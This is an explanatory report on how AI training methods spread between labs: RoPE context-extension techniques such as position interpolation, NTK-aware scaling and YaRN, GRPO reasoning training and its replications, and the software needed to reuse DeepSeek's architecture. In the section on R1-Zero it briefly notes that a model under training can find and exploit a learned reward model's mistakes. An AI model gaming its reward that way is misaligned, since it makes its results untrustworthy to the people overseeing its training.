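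DeepSeek may have borrowed this improvement as well. Tan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, reuses token selections and some of the stored keys and values across layers. The model came out less than three months after GLM-5.2, probably too soon for DeepSeek to have copied the idea from that model and pretrained its own. DeepSeek could have taken the idea from the *IndexCache* paper, which came out six months before V4.1-Flash, but it could also have had the idea independently. The evidence that DeepSeek borrows from Zhipu is therefore much weaker than the evidence for borrowing in the other direction.

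## How did hobbyists' methods for longer context reach the major labs?

Extending a trained model's context takes even less work than adding DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). In the summer of 2023, people posting on Reddit and a personal blog worked out several ways to do it. Alibaba used one of them in Qwen-7B within about two months. YaRN, which grew out of these posts, is still in use in 2026. All these methods change how rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes a token's position.

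### How RoPE encodes position

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin. In a vector of d numbers, the angle for pair i at position m is:

angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

The pairs are numbered from 0 to d/2 − 1, and the base b is normally 10,000. The positions of two tokens affect their attention score only through the distance between them. For example, a query at position 105 and a key at position 100 differ by the same angles as a query at 1,005 and a key at 1,000.

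In Meta's LLaMA, the model most hobbyists were using in early 2023, each attention head uses vectors of 128 numbers, grouped into 64 pairs. Pair 0 makes a full rotation every 6.3 tokens, which helps the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, while pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens.

Meta trained LLaMA on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Over that length, 41 of the 64 pairs of dimensions that encode position complete at least one turn, so training covers their full range of angles. The other 23 complete only part of a turn, so longer texts can rotate them to angles that did not occur in training. Pair 63, for example, rotates by only 14 degrees in 2,048 tokens but would reach 54 degrees in a text of 8,192.

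The model fails badly at these unfamiliar angles. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, measured LLaMA 7B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to above 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's. The model couldn't even use nearby text at these positions. The paper explains this by treating the attention score as a sum of waves, one for each pair, which can stay small at every distance seen in training and become huge just beyond. In one example, a curve that stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to 2,048 tokens exceeded 8,000 at longer distances.

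Simply training LLaMA on longer texts for more than 10,000 steps increased the context it could use only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### Position interpolation

A hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a team at Meta independently found the same solution, position interpolation. It divides every position by s, the factor by which the context grows. When the context grows from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, s is 4, so token 8,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 used to have. Every angle is then within the range used in training.

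Meta published its paper in June 2023. Just before publication, Meta's researchers heard about kaiokendev's blog post, which described the same extension to 8,192 tokens, and they acknowledged it as concurrent work. They also noted that others on Reddit and GitHub had already started using the idea.

Without further training, position interpolation kept LLaMA 7B's perplexity below 20 at 8,192 tokens. After 200 training steps, the extended model's perplexity was lower than the original's had been at 2,048 tokens, and after 1,000 steps it was 6.95.

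### Changing the base

Position interpolation slows down all the pairs, including the fast ones that distinguish neighbouring tokens. With s = 4, two adjacent tokens differ by only a quarter of a radian in pair 0. A Reddit user called bloc97 noticed this problem soon after Meta's paper appeared and proposed raising the base instead:

b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

For a fourfold extension of a model with heads of 128 numbers, this gives:

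b′ = 10,000 × 4^(128/126) ≈ 40,900

Pair 0 still rotates by one radian per token, because any base raised to the power of zero is 1. Pair 63 becomes exactly four times slower, as with position interpolation, so at token 8,192 it reaches the 14 degrees it used to reach at token 2,048. The pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts. The method is called "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that explains why networks have trouble learning fine detail from slowly varying inputs.

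The table shows how many tokens some of the pairs need for a full turn, before and after a fourfold extension of LLaMA. The last column is for a later method by bloc97.

| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 62.8 | 251 | 89.3 | 62.8 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 | 2,062 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 217,640 | 217,640 | 217,640 |

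bloc97 reported deriving the formula during a lunch break and implementing it in three lines of code. The formula worked on LLaMA 7B without any training, and bloc97 shared a notebook where others could try it.

The NTK-aware method has a weakness in the middle pairs. In LLaMA, pair 45 rotates by about 181 degrees over 2,048 tokens. With the new base, it reaches 269 degrees at token 8,192, so the model is again given angles that did not occur in training. Users therefore had to set s higher than the extension they wanted. In bloc97's own test, the NTK-aware method needed a factor of 8 to match the context that position interpolation achieved with 4. After further training on long texts, the NTK-aware method did worse than position interpolation.

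### From Reddit to the YaRN paper

Two improvements followed, and a blog post by the research group EleutherAI traces both to informal posts. The first, "Dynamic NTK", came from the Reddit user emozilla. With a fixed s, a model may do slightly worse even on short texts that need no extension. The dynamic version sets s to the current text length divided by the trained length, but never below 1. LLaMA therefore runs unchanged on a text of 1,000 tokens, and s rises to 1.46 at 3,000 tokens. The software has to store unrotated keys in the KV cache, because the angles of all earlier tokens change whenever s does.

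The second improvement, "NTK-by-parts", appeared in a GitHub pull request by bloc97. It adjusts each pair's speed according to how many turns the pair completes within the trained length. With the settings that worked best for LLaMA, the 17 pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed. The 23 pairs that complete less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, which keeps their angles within the range covered in training. The remaining 24 get a mixture of the two speeds.

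YaRN combines this method with a small change to the attention scores. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, found that longer texts worked better if they multiplied every score by:

(0.1 × ln s + 1)²

For a fourfold extension, YaRN raises the attention scores by about 30%, which concentrates attention on the tokens that match best. The formula for this increase was fitted to experiments with LLaMA rather than derived from theory.

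The contact addresses on the paper suggest that Bowen Peng is bloc97 and Jeffrey Quesnelle is emozilla. Both listed the open-model group Nous Research as their affiliation, so "hobbyist" fits how they first published the methods better than it fits their later work. The paper came out on 31 August 2023, and cebtenzzre (2023), in *llama*, announced it that day in a GitHub discussion. This programmer was already adding NTK-by-parts to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, and switched to adding YaRN five days later.

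Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B's context window from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 with 600 training steps, using texts of only 65,536 tokens. The extended model's perplexity on long documents fell from 3.56 at 8,192 tokens to 2.37 at 131,072, so it made some use of the additional text.

The extension reduced some accuracy on short questions. Extending the original LLaMA 7B's context sixteenfold lowered its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 35.7 to 30.0 with YaRN and to 25.9 with position interpolation. With NTK-by-parts alone the score was 32.7, so YaRN's change to the attention scores doesn't improve everything. Llama 2 7B lost only about two points when its context was extended 32-fold.

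### Who used the methods, and whom they credited

The table gives lags in calendar months, counted from June 2023 for the NTK-aware method and its dynamic version. For YaRN, the count starts in September because its paper came out on August 31.

| Model | Released | Method | Lag in months | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | August 2023 | Dynamic NTK | 2 | bloc97 |
| Code Llama | August 2023 | Higher base | 2 | bloc97, for concurrent work |
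| TeleChat | January 2024 | Dynamic NTK | 7 | bloc97 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | YaRN | 8 | Peng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | YaRN | 15 | Peng and colleagues |

Alibaba's case is the clearest. It released Qwen-7B on 3 August, according to its release notes (Qwen, 2023). In September, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) cited bloc97 by username for the NTK-aware method in *Qwen Technical Report*. They had trained their models on texts of 2,048 tokens and applied the method only when running them. They called the dynamic version "a trivial extension" and cited the YaRN paper for it, without mentioning emozilla's earlier Reddit post.

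It is less clear whether Meta borrowed anything for Code Llama, a set of programming models it released the same month. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and then trained on texts of 16,384 tokens. They credit bloc97 in a footnote with proposing the same approach "concurrently", but Peng and colleagues list Code Llama as an adopter of the NTK-aware method. Meta's choice of base slightly favours its own account. For the fourfold extension from Llama 2's 4,096 tokens to 16,384, bloc97's formula gives a base of 40,900, far below Meta's million. But Meta wanted the model to handle texts of up to 100,000 tokens, and could have started from bloc97's idea without using the formula.

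Zhipu may have adopted position interpolation even faster. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists the method for ChatGLM2 and dates that model to June 2023, the month of Meta's paper. But the date may refer to the first version of ChatGLM2 rather than the one with the longer context, so the survey doesn't establish that Zhipu adopted the method that month. The *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) is better evidence that the Reddit methods kept spreading. It cites bloc97 and describes using Dynamic NTK, along with training on progressively longer texts, to extend the model's context to 96,000 tokens.

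DeepSeek borrowed YaRN's settings as well as its method. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) gives the same limits that Peng and colleagues had chosen for LLaMA, 1 turn and 32 turns, and notes that DeepSeek-V2 used them too. DeepSeek kept them in V3, although in multi-head latent attention (MLA) it applied YaRN only to the separate rotary key. V3 went from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and then to 131,072, with 1,000 steps at each length. From the batch sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each stage comes to:

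1,000 × 1,920 × 32,768 = 1,000 × 480 × 131,072 = 62.9 billion tokens

The two stages together added less than 1% to V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Other developers' configuration files also show the influence of these methods, though they don't credit sources. Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has its own scaling rule, listed in its file as "llama3", so a search for "yarn" would miss it. The rule works like NTK-by-parts, except that pairs keep their full speed if they complete more than 4 turns, rather than more than 32. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, released 22 and 23 months after the YaRN paper, both use YaRN itself. Kimi K2 probably got YaRN along with the rest of DeepSeek-V3's design, so its lag is weak evidence of when Moonshot learned of the method.

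Some developers combined a higher base with YaRN. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, lists both for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Alibaba was still using YaRN three years after the YaRN paper. Raschka lists an experimental Qwen model from 2026 with 125 billion core parameters that accepts 262,144 tokens, or a million with YaRN.

Labs that borrowed these methods generally credited someone. DeepSeek, for example, cited the YaRN paper, which credits bloc97 and emozilla under what appear to be their real names. That citation leaves out kaiokendev, whom the paper cites but does not list as a co-author.

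### Why the first methods spread so quickly

Position interpolation and the NTK-aware method change only the rotation angles, so a programmer can add them in a few lines without changing the weights or the rest of the attention code. YaRN also changes the attention scores, but it is almost as simple to add. The software can build that change into the rotations it computes in advance, so the model runs no slower.

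Su Jianlin, RoPE's lead author, proposed a different method, ReRoPE, in 2023. It also lengthened the context without training, and with it Llama 2 13B's predictions kept improving up to 16,000 tokens. But ReRoPE required computing attention twice and did not work with FlashAttention 2, the standard fast attention software. Peng and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons, and a company running a model for many users would have had similar objections.

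The methods were also quick to test. Anyone who had LLaMA's weights could run bloc97's notebook and compare perplexities the same day. Even the versions that needed training took little compute, according to estimates from Peng and colleagues, which give times for one NVIDIA A100 chip.

| Model | Method | Context in tokens | Training time in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | YaRN | 32,000 | 128 |
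| Llama 2 7B | YaRN | 64,000 | 256 |
| Llama 2 7B | YaRN | 128,000 | 384 |
| LLaMA 7B | Position interpolation | 16,000 | 640 |
| Code Llama 7B | Higher base | About 100,000 | 6,400 |

The first would take 16 hours on a machine with eight such chips. The comparison makes YaRN look somewhat better than it is, because the developers trained for different numbers of steps, and Meta may have trained for longer than it needed to.

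YaRN took longer than Dynamic NTK to reach a major developer's model, even though it worked better and came with a paper and code. Alibaba could apply Dynamic NTK to a model it had already trained, whereas DeepSeek used YaRN in a separate training stage for a new flagship. The eight months YaRN took therefore include some of the time DeepSeek spent developing that model.

### Doing without rotary embeddings

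Some developers now avoid the problem by removing RoPE, which leaves no angles to rescale. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no position embeddings in any layer. Raschka notes that Moonshot had already done this in Kimi Linear, the smaller model in which it introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), and describes K3 as the first frontier-level model he knows of without position embeddings. K3.1 Pro, released in November, has none either. K3 and K3.1 Pro both accept about a million tokens.

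K3 still has information about word order because its KDA layers gradually reduce the influence of older tokens, so changing the order changes the result. Even ordinary attention gives a language model some information about order, because each token can attend only to those before it. Rozière and colleagues mention research from 2022 and 2023 suggesting that such models don't need explicit position information, but they didn't test this.

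Most developers who are moving away from RoPE have removed it from only some layers. Raschka's gallery includes six models from October and November 2026, among them Meta's Muse Spark Open, that use RoPE in sliding-window layers and no position embeddings in the layers that attend to the whole text. A layer with a window of 512 tokens never compares tokens further apart than that, so a longer text doesn't produce rotation angles that were absent from training.

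Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* proposes keeping RoPE during training and removing it afterwards. Sakana argues that RoPE is critical for training but then becomes the main obstacle to longer contexts. Moonshot successfully trained K3 without RoPE, which seems to contradict the claim that training requires it. K3's KDA layers may explain the difference, since they provide information about order that a model with only ordinary attention would lack. A developer whose model has only ordinary attention may therefore still need RoPE for pretraining, and could use Sakana's method to remove it later without starting again.

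## How fast did GRPO reasoning training spread after DeepSeek-R1?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), like the methods for longer context, works on a model that has already been trained, but it still spread slowly at first. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, and the clearest case of another developer using it that year is Alibaba, in its mathematics models. DeepSeek then released R1 on 20 January 2025. A university group posted a small replication five days later, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a model trained with GRPO 23 days after R1. Matching R1's results was much harder, and some of the gains replicators reported shrank when other researchers retested the models.

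### How GRPO works

Reinforcement learning has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for language models, trains a second model, called the value model, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes two drawbacks of the value model. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to make a prediction at every token, although the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

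GRPO does without the value model. The model in training answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. In the simplest version, a rule gives each answer a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The software then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all 8 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

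Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, A. Training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, including any sensible steps in a wrong answer. To keep the changes small, GRPO borrows a limit from PPO. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, which gives a ratio r, and maximises the average of:

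min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer started with a probability of 10%, raising that probability beyond 12% brings no further benefit. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty when the model drifts too far from an earlier copy of itself.

### Eleven months with few users

DeepSeek first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, whose score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful but modest, and readers could easily have taken GRPO for a version of PPO that needed less compute.

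Alibaba adopted GRPO within seven months. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2024) describes using it for both Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba used a learned reward model, a separate network trained to judge answers. It also had earlier models try each question 8 times and kept only the questions with 2 to 5 correct answers, which avoids most groups with no advantage to learn from.

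Ai2 trained its Tülu 3 models of November 2024 with rewards that a program could verify, as DeepSeek later did with R1, but it used PPO instead of GRPO. Both GRPO and rule-based rewards were therefore public before R1, in different developers' models.

DeepSeek combined them in R1-Zero, an experimental model published with R1. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek's first use of GRPO, with figures from *DeepSeekMath* and a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and its 2024 test has 30 problems.

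| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 7 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum answer length | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Source of the reward | Learned reward model | Rules for correctness and format |
| Result | MATH: 46.8% to 51.7% | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The answers grew longer during training, and the model checked its own work more often, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the model being trained can find and exploit their mistakes.

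R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on examples.

The results showed other developers that a simple method was enough if the base model was strong and had room for long answers. DeepSeek also saved them some work by reporting failures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the path from GRPO to R1, notes that the first version of the R1 paper described two unsuccessful attempts, one that rewarded individual reasoning steps and one that searched through a tree of possible solutions. Other groups were pursuing both approaches at the time.

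### The first weeks after R1

The table shows the early replications with a firm date.

| Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 5 | SimpleRL: results and code for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO |
| 30 January | 10 | Mini-R1: a tutorial that uses GRPO on a small model |
| 2 February | 13 | Open-R1: the first parts of a public training pipeline |
| 12 February | 23 | Tülu 3.1 8B: a released model trained with GRPO |

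SimpleRL's five days are a misleading measure of adoption lag because its developers, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), had completed many of their experiments before R1 came out and had arrived at a similar approach independently. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 8,000 problems from MATH, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. TinyZero, another early replication, also used PPO. It taught a 3-billion-parameter model to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

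Schmid's *Mini-R1* (2025) tried to reproduce R1-Zero's self-checking with GRPO. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project had a more ambitious goal, to recreate R1 with all its missing parts. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported this effort on 28 January, when it had only been announced. The project's page, *open r1*, dates the first working pieces to 2 February.

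Tülu 3.1 is the earliest of the four that best fits the definition of adoption, since Ai2 changed its method and released the resulting model. Ai2 could move quickly because it already had the data, the rules for checking answers and a finished model to improve. According to *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, Ai2 changed only the final stage of reinforcement learning, from PPO to GRPO. The new model did better than its predecessor on almost every test, but Ai2 had also tuned other settings, so GRPO may not explain all of the improvement.

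Xiaomi's MiMo-7B followed in April, three months after R1 and 14 months after *DeepSeekMath*. Xiaomi pretrained its own base model, while most replicators started from someone else's. Meta moved more slowly. It reportedly set up special teams to study R1 (The Decoder, *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*), but Llama 4, also released in April, had no explicit reinforcement learning for reasoning, according to Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

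### What the replications had in common

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications of the first few months and compares 15 models trained with reinforcement learning. Only five used GRPO under that name, while three used PPO and seven used modified versions of these methods or simpler relatives. The idea that spread most widely was therefore rule-based rewards for long reasoning, and GRPO was one of several ways to apply them.

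PPO also worked well. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it without a KL penalty, and, as with DeepSeek, both scores and answer lengths rose with more training. The Logic-RL project found GRPO the weakest of three algorithms, though it trained only on logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the algorithms differ little in theory.

The replication teams agreed more about data. They preferred problems the model solved only some of the time and removed those a program could not check reliably, such as proofs. Several gradually raised the maximum answer length during training. Most teams that examined the KL penalty dropped it because it held the model too close to its starting point, but two kept it and still reported large gains.

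DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor its exact settings, so replicators had to build their own datasets. Those for reinforcement learning ranged from about 1,000 problems to 773,000. Other groups skipped reinforcement learning and trained models to imitate written solutions, most of them generated by R1. Their datasets ranged from 817 examples to 1.4 million. Many of the mathematics collections drew on the same sources, and some contained problems from MATH500, a popular test, so high scores on that test may partly reflect memorised answers.

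Of the 15 models in these replications, all but MiMo also started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, either directly or through versions that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a later study of ten base models, warns that Qwen2.5 may not be representative, because its base models already followed instructions and checked their own work before any reinforcement learning.

Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-Math partly on text written by Qwen2-Math, which it had trained with GRPO. Replicators who began with Qwen2.5-Math were therefore using a model that GRPO had already influenced indirectly, so their success with a few thousand problems is weak evidence of how well the method would work on another company's base model.

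### Using the method and matching the result

A developer who uses R1's method may not match R1's results. The table lists reported AIME 2024 scores for models with 32 billion parameters, taken from the survey by Zhang and colleagues. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small-scale test of R1-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1% |
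| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0% |
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 79.7% |

Other developers matched or beat DeepSeek's result using reinforcement learning on the same base model. But Skywork-OR1, the only one of their models to reach R1's level on this test, started from a model trained on R1's outputs, so its developers reproduced only part of the training process and relied on R1 for the rest.

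Many of the smaller gains were also less certain than they looked. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the choices a model makes when sampling its answers. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. On a test with 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the prompt format also affected the scores, and switching hardware changed them by up to 8 points.

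They then retested published models under the same conditions, running each one ten times on AIME. The table compares some of their averages with the reported scores that Zhang and colleagues collected.

| Model | Reported AIME 2024 | Retested | Starting model, retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 37.0% | 28.7% |
| Light-R1-7B | 59.1% | 53.0% | 52.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 43.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% |

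DeepScaleR kept a substantial gain, but Light-R1's gain almost disappeared. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported improvements of 10% to 15% on several tests, were not significantly better than the model they started from. Among the models built on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter version, only DeepScaleR improved clearly on both old and new tests. Others did better on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which suggests that they overfit the older problems.

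Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model. On MATH500, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. Alibaba's own finished version, which was trained with GRPO in its last stage, scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning (training on example answers) might be enough to beat reinforcement learning, but the comparison is flawed because GRPO is itself reinforcement learning.

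Imitating R1's answers was a more reliable way to get close to DeepSeek's smaller models. In the same retests, Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for DeepSeek's, a difference well within the variation between runs. The study mainly covers models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so it gives little reason to doubt R1's much larger gains or the results for 32-billion-parameter models.

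### How the recipe changed

Developers began modifying GRPO almost at once. In March 2025, ByteDance published DAPO, which addresses several problems with the original. One is that the model's answers to a question can become nearly identical, leaving it few new approaches to learn from. GRPO uses a setting called ε to limit how much a token's probability can rise, in relative terms, at each training step. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO raises this limit so that unlikely tokens can rise further. It also discards groups in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong, much as Alibaba had filtered its questions in 2024.

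DeepSeek had apparently faced the same problem with the limit. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε as 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold. It also warns that a lower value can hurt performance, which would have helped early replicators.

Dr. GRPO, also from March 2025, removes two divisions from the GRPO formula. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This can encourage long, wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which doubles the advantages for a question the model gets right in 4 of 8 attempts but triples them for one it gets right only once. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group mean, as Moonshot had already done for Kimi k1.5 in January.

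CISPO, a later variant that MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in June 2025, changes how the limit works. Under the usual rule, a token that passes the limit can drop out of the update. That may exclude rare but important words, such as a "however" that begins a correction. CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model still learns from it.

Alibaba's GSPO, from July 2025, uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the whole answer, adjusted for length, instead of a ratio for each token. This makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, where an update can send a token to different experts and sharply change its probability. *DeepSeek-R1* also writes the ratio for whole answers, but *DeepSeekMath* writes it for single tokens, so DeepSeek may only have shortened the notation in *DeepSeek-R1*.

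These changes spread faster than GRPO had. Xiaomi used DAPO's higher limit and group filtering in MiMo-7B about a month after ByteDance published them. Developers also freely combine parts of different methods. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO and rewards only correctness. *AgentMath* (2025) uses the name GRPO for a version with DAPO's higher limit and no KL penalty.

DeepSeek was still using a modified GRPO for V3.2 in late 2025. It is harder to tell which variant each 2026 flagship model uses, because configuration files do not record the training method and "GRPO" can now refer to many combinations of modifications. Researchers have not settled on a best version. In November 2026, *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) questioned whether GRPO needs the probability ratio it inherited from PPO.

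## What software and hardware does a second developer need first?

A developer who wants to use another company's attention design needs software as well as the equations. Someone has to write fast kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip (GPU). The developer's training framework has to split the new layers across hundreds or thousands of chips. A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, also has to support the layers before anyone can offer the model to users. Moonshot and Mistral avoided much of this work by copying DeepSeek-V3's whole architecture.

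### Software for multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory only if the inference engine works directly with the stored latents instead of expanding them into full keys and values. The expanded form takes less computation when the engine reads prompts, so its programmers have to write and tune two versions of the layer. DeepSeek released FlashMLA, its own kernels for MLA, and DeepEP, a library that moves tokens between the chips holding different experts.

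Other developers could use MLA early on. MiniCPM3-4B used it in September 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. When Moonshot released Moonlight in February 2025, popular serving engines could already run V3's architecture. Six of the eight model families that adopted MLA by December 2026 did so 7 to 21 months after Moonlight, which is too long a delay for a lack of serving software to explain.

It is harder to tell when training software began to support MLA. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v3.model* documents a ready-made DeepSeek-V3 model for one of the company's training frameworks, but large developers often use their own frameworks, and outsiders can't see when those added support. Basic support may not be enough. Zhipu's training code could run MLA, but MLA performed well only after Zhipu changed how the Muon optimizer updated MLA's matrices.

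### Copying the whole architecture

After Kimi K2's release, Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on the software for running it, explained that Moonshot had kept V3's architecture because none of the alternatives it tried had done better. K2 already combined a new optimizer with more parameters than V3, and the team did not want to add a third untested change. V3 also cost about as much to train and run as Moonshot could afford, so K2's costs had to stay close to V3's.

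Moonshot planned K2 around DeepSeek's published method for serving V3, which spreads the experts over many chips. In Liu's example with 128 chips, each chip holds two routed experts and one shared expert per layer of V3, about 7.5 GB of weights. With K2's 384 experts, each chip holds three routed experts and the shared one, about 10 GB. The chip has to read these weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so the extra 2.5 GB would slow the model down. Halving the number of attention heads saved about 5 GB of reading on each chip, which more than made up for the additional experts. Moonshot could do this calculation before training K2 because DeepSeek had described its serving system as well as its model.

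Moonshot also reused DeepSeek's model class, the code that builds the network, "to save redevelopment effort", according to the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*. Moonshot converted the weights to the shapes this class expects and labelled the model "kimi_k2" so that engines could distinguish it from V3. If an engine doesn't recognise that label, users can change it to "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file to run the model.

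Serving K2 on a large scale still took some work, but not much time. On 20 July 2025, about ten days after K2's release, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described how to run it on 128 NVIDIA H200 chips. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, adapted its existing setup for DeepSeek's models to K2's 384 experts. That setup uses one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate text.

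Mistral kept even more of V3's dimensions in Mistral Large 3. In the table, V3's settings come from Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3*, a later K2 model's from SemiAnalysis, and Mistral's from ApX, a third-party model directory.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.7-Code | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
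| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Numbers in the MLA latent | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 256 | 384 | 128 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

Mistral's fewer, wider experts need the same memory and the same computation per token as V3's, but the routers differ. According to Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models*, Mistral's router uses softmax, which makes the experts' scores add up to a fixed total, whereas V3's router scores each expert separately.

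Mistral named its weights differently from DeepSeek, but programmers of inference engines could still reuse DeepSeek code. Mistral Large 3 uses a draft model for speculative decoding, and vLLM's class for that draft model extends its DeepSeek-V2 class and translates the weight names. This is direct evidence of reuse only for the draft model. In the GitHub discussion *Mistral 3 large*, a participant described the main model as essentially DeepSeek-V3 with different names and added vision, and thought it would not be hard to add to llama.cpp.

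NVIDIA also reported that its software for spreading experts across chips worked well with Mistral Large 3 despite the model's smaller number of experts. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, NVIDIA's engineers added support for the model to SGLang and to their own engine, TensorRT-LLM. But copying did not remove all the work. On the download page, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral AI apologises for not having had time to add the model to Hugging Face's Transformers library and recommends vLLM instead.

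Soofi S reuses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano architecture unchanged, so its developers had no new layers to write kernels for, and engines that ran NVIDIA's model should have needed little or no change. Raschka notes that keeping the architecture also isolates the effect of their data and training recipe. They still had to pay for pretraining on 26.68 trillion tokens.

### Shared code as a measure of borrowing

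Türkoğlu's counts of borrowed code in Transformers partly reflect how the library's programmers work. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) describes a library with a million lines of code and more than 400 model architectures, so the programmers have good reason to share code wherever they can. One of them estimated in a Hugging Face post that explicit inheritance cuts the work of maintaining the library by a factor of about 15.

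Before Hugging Face introduced its modular system, each model had its own copy of the attention code. Hugging Face's *Modular transformers* says many of these copies were identical. Counting inherited code can therefore miss borrowing that happened before the system existed.

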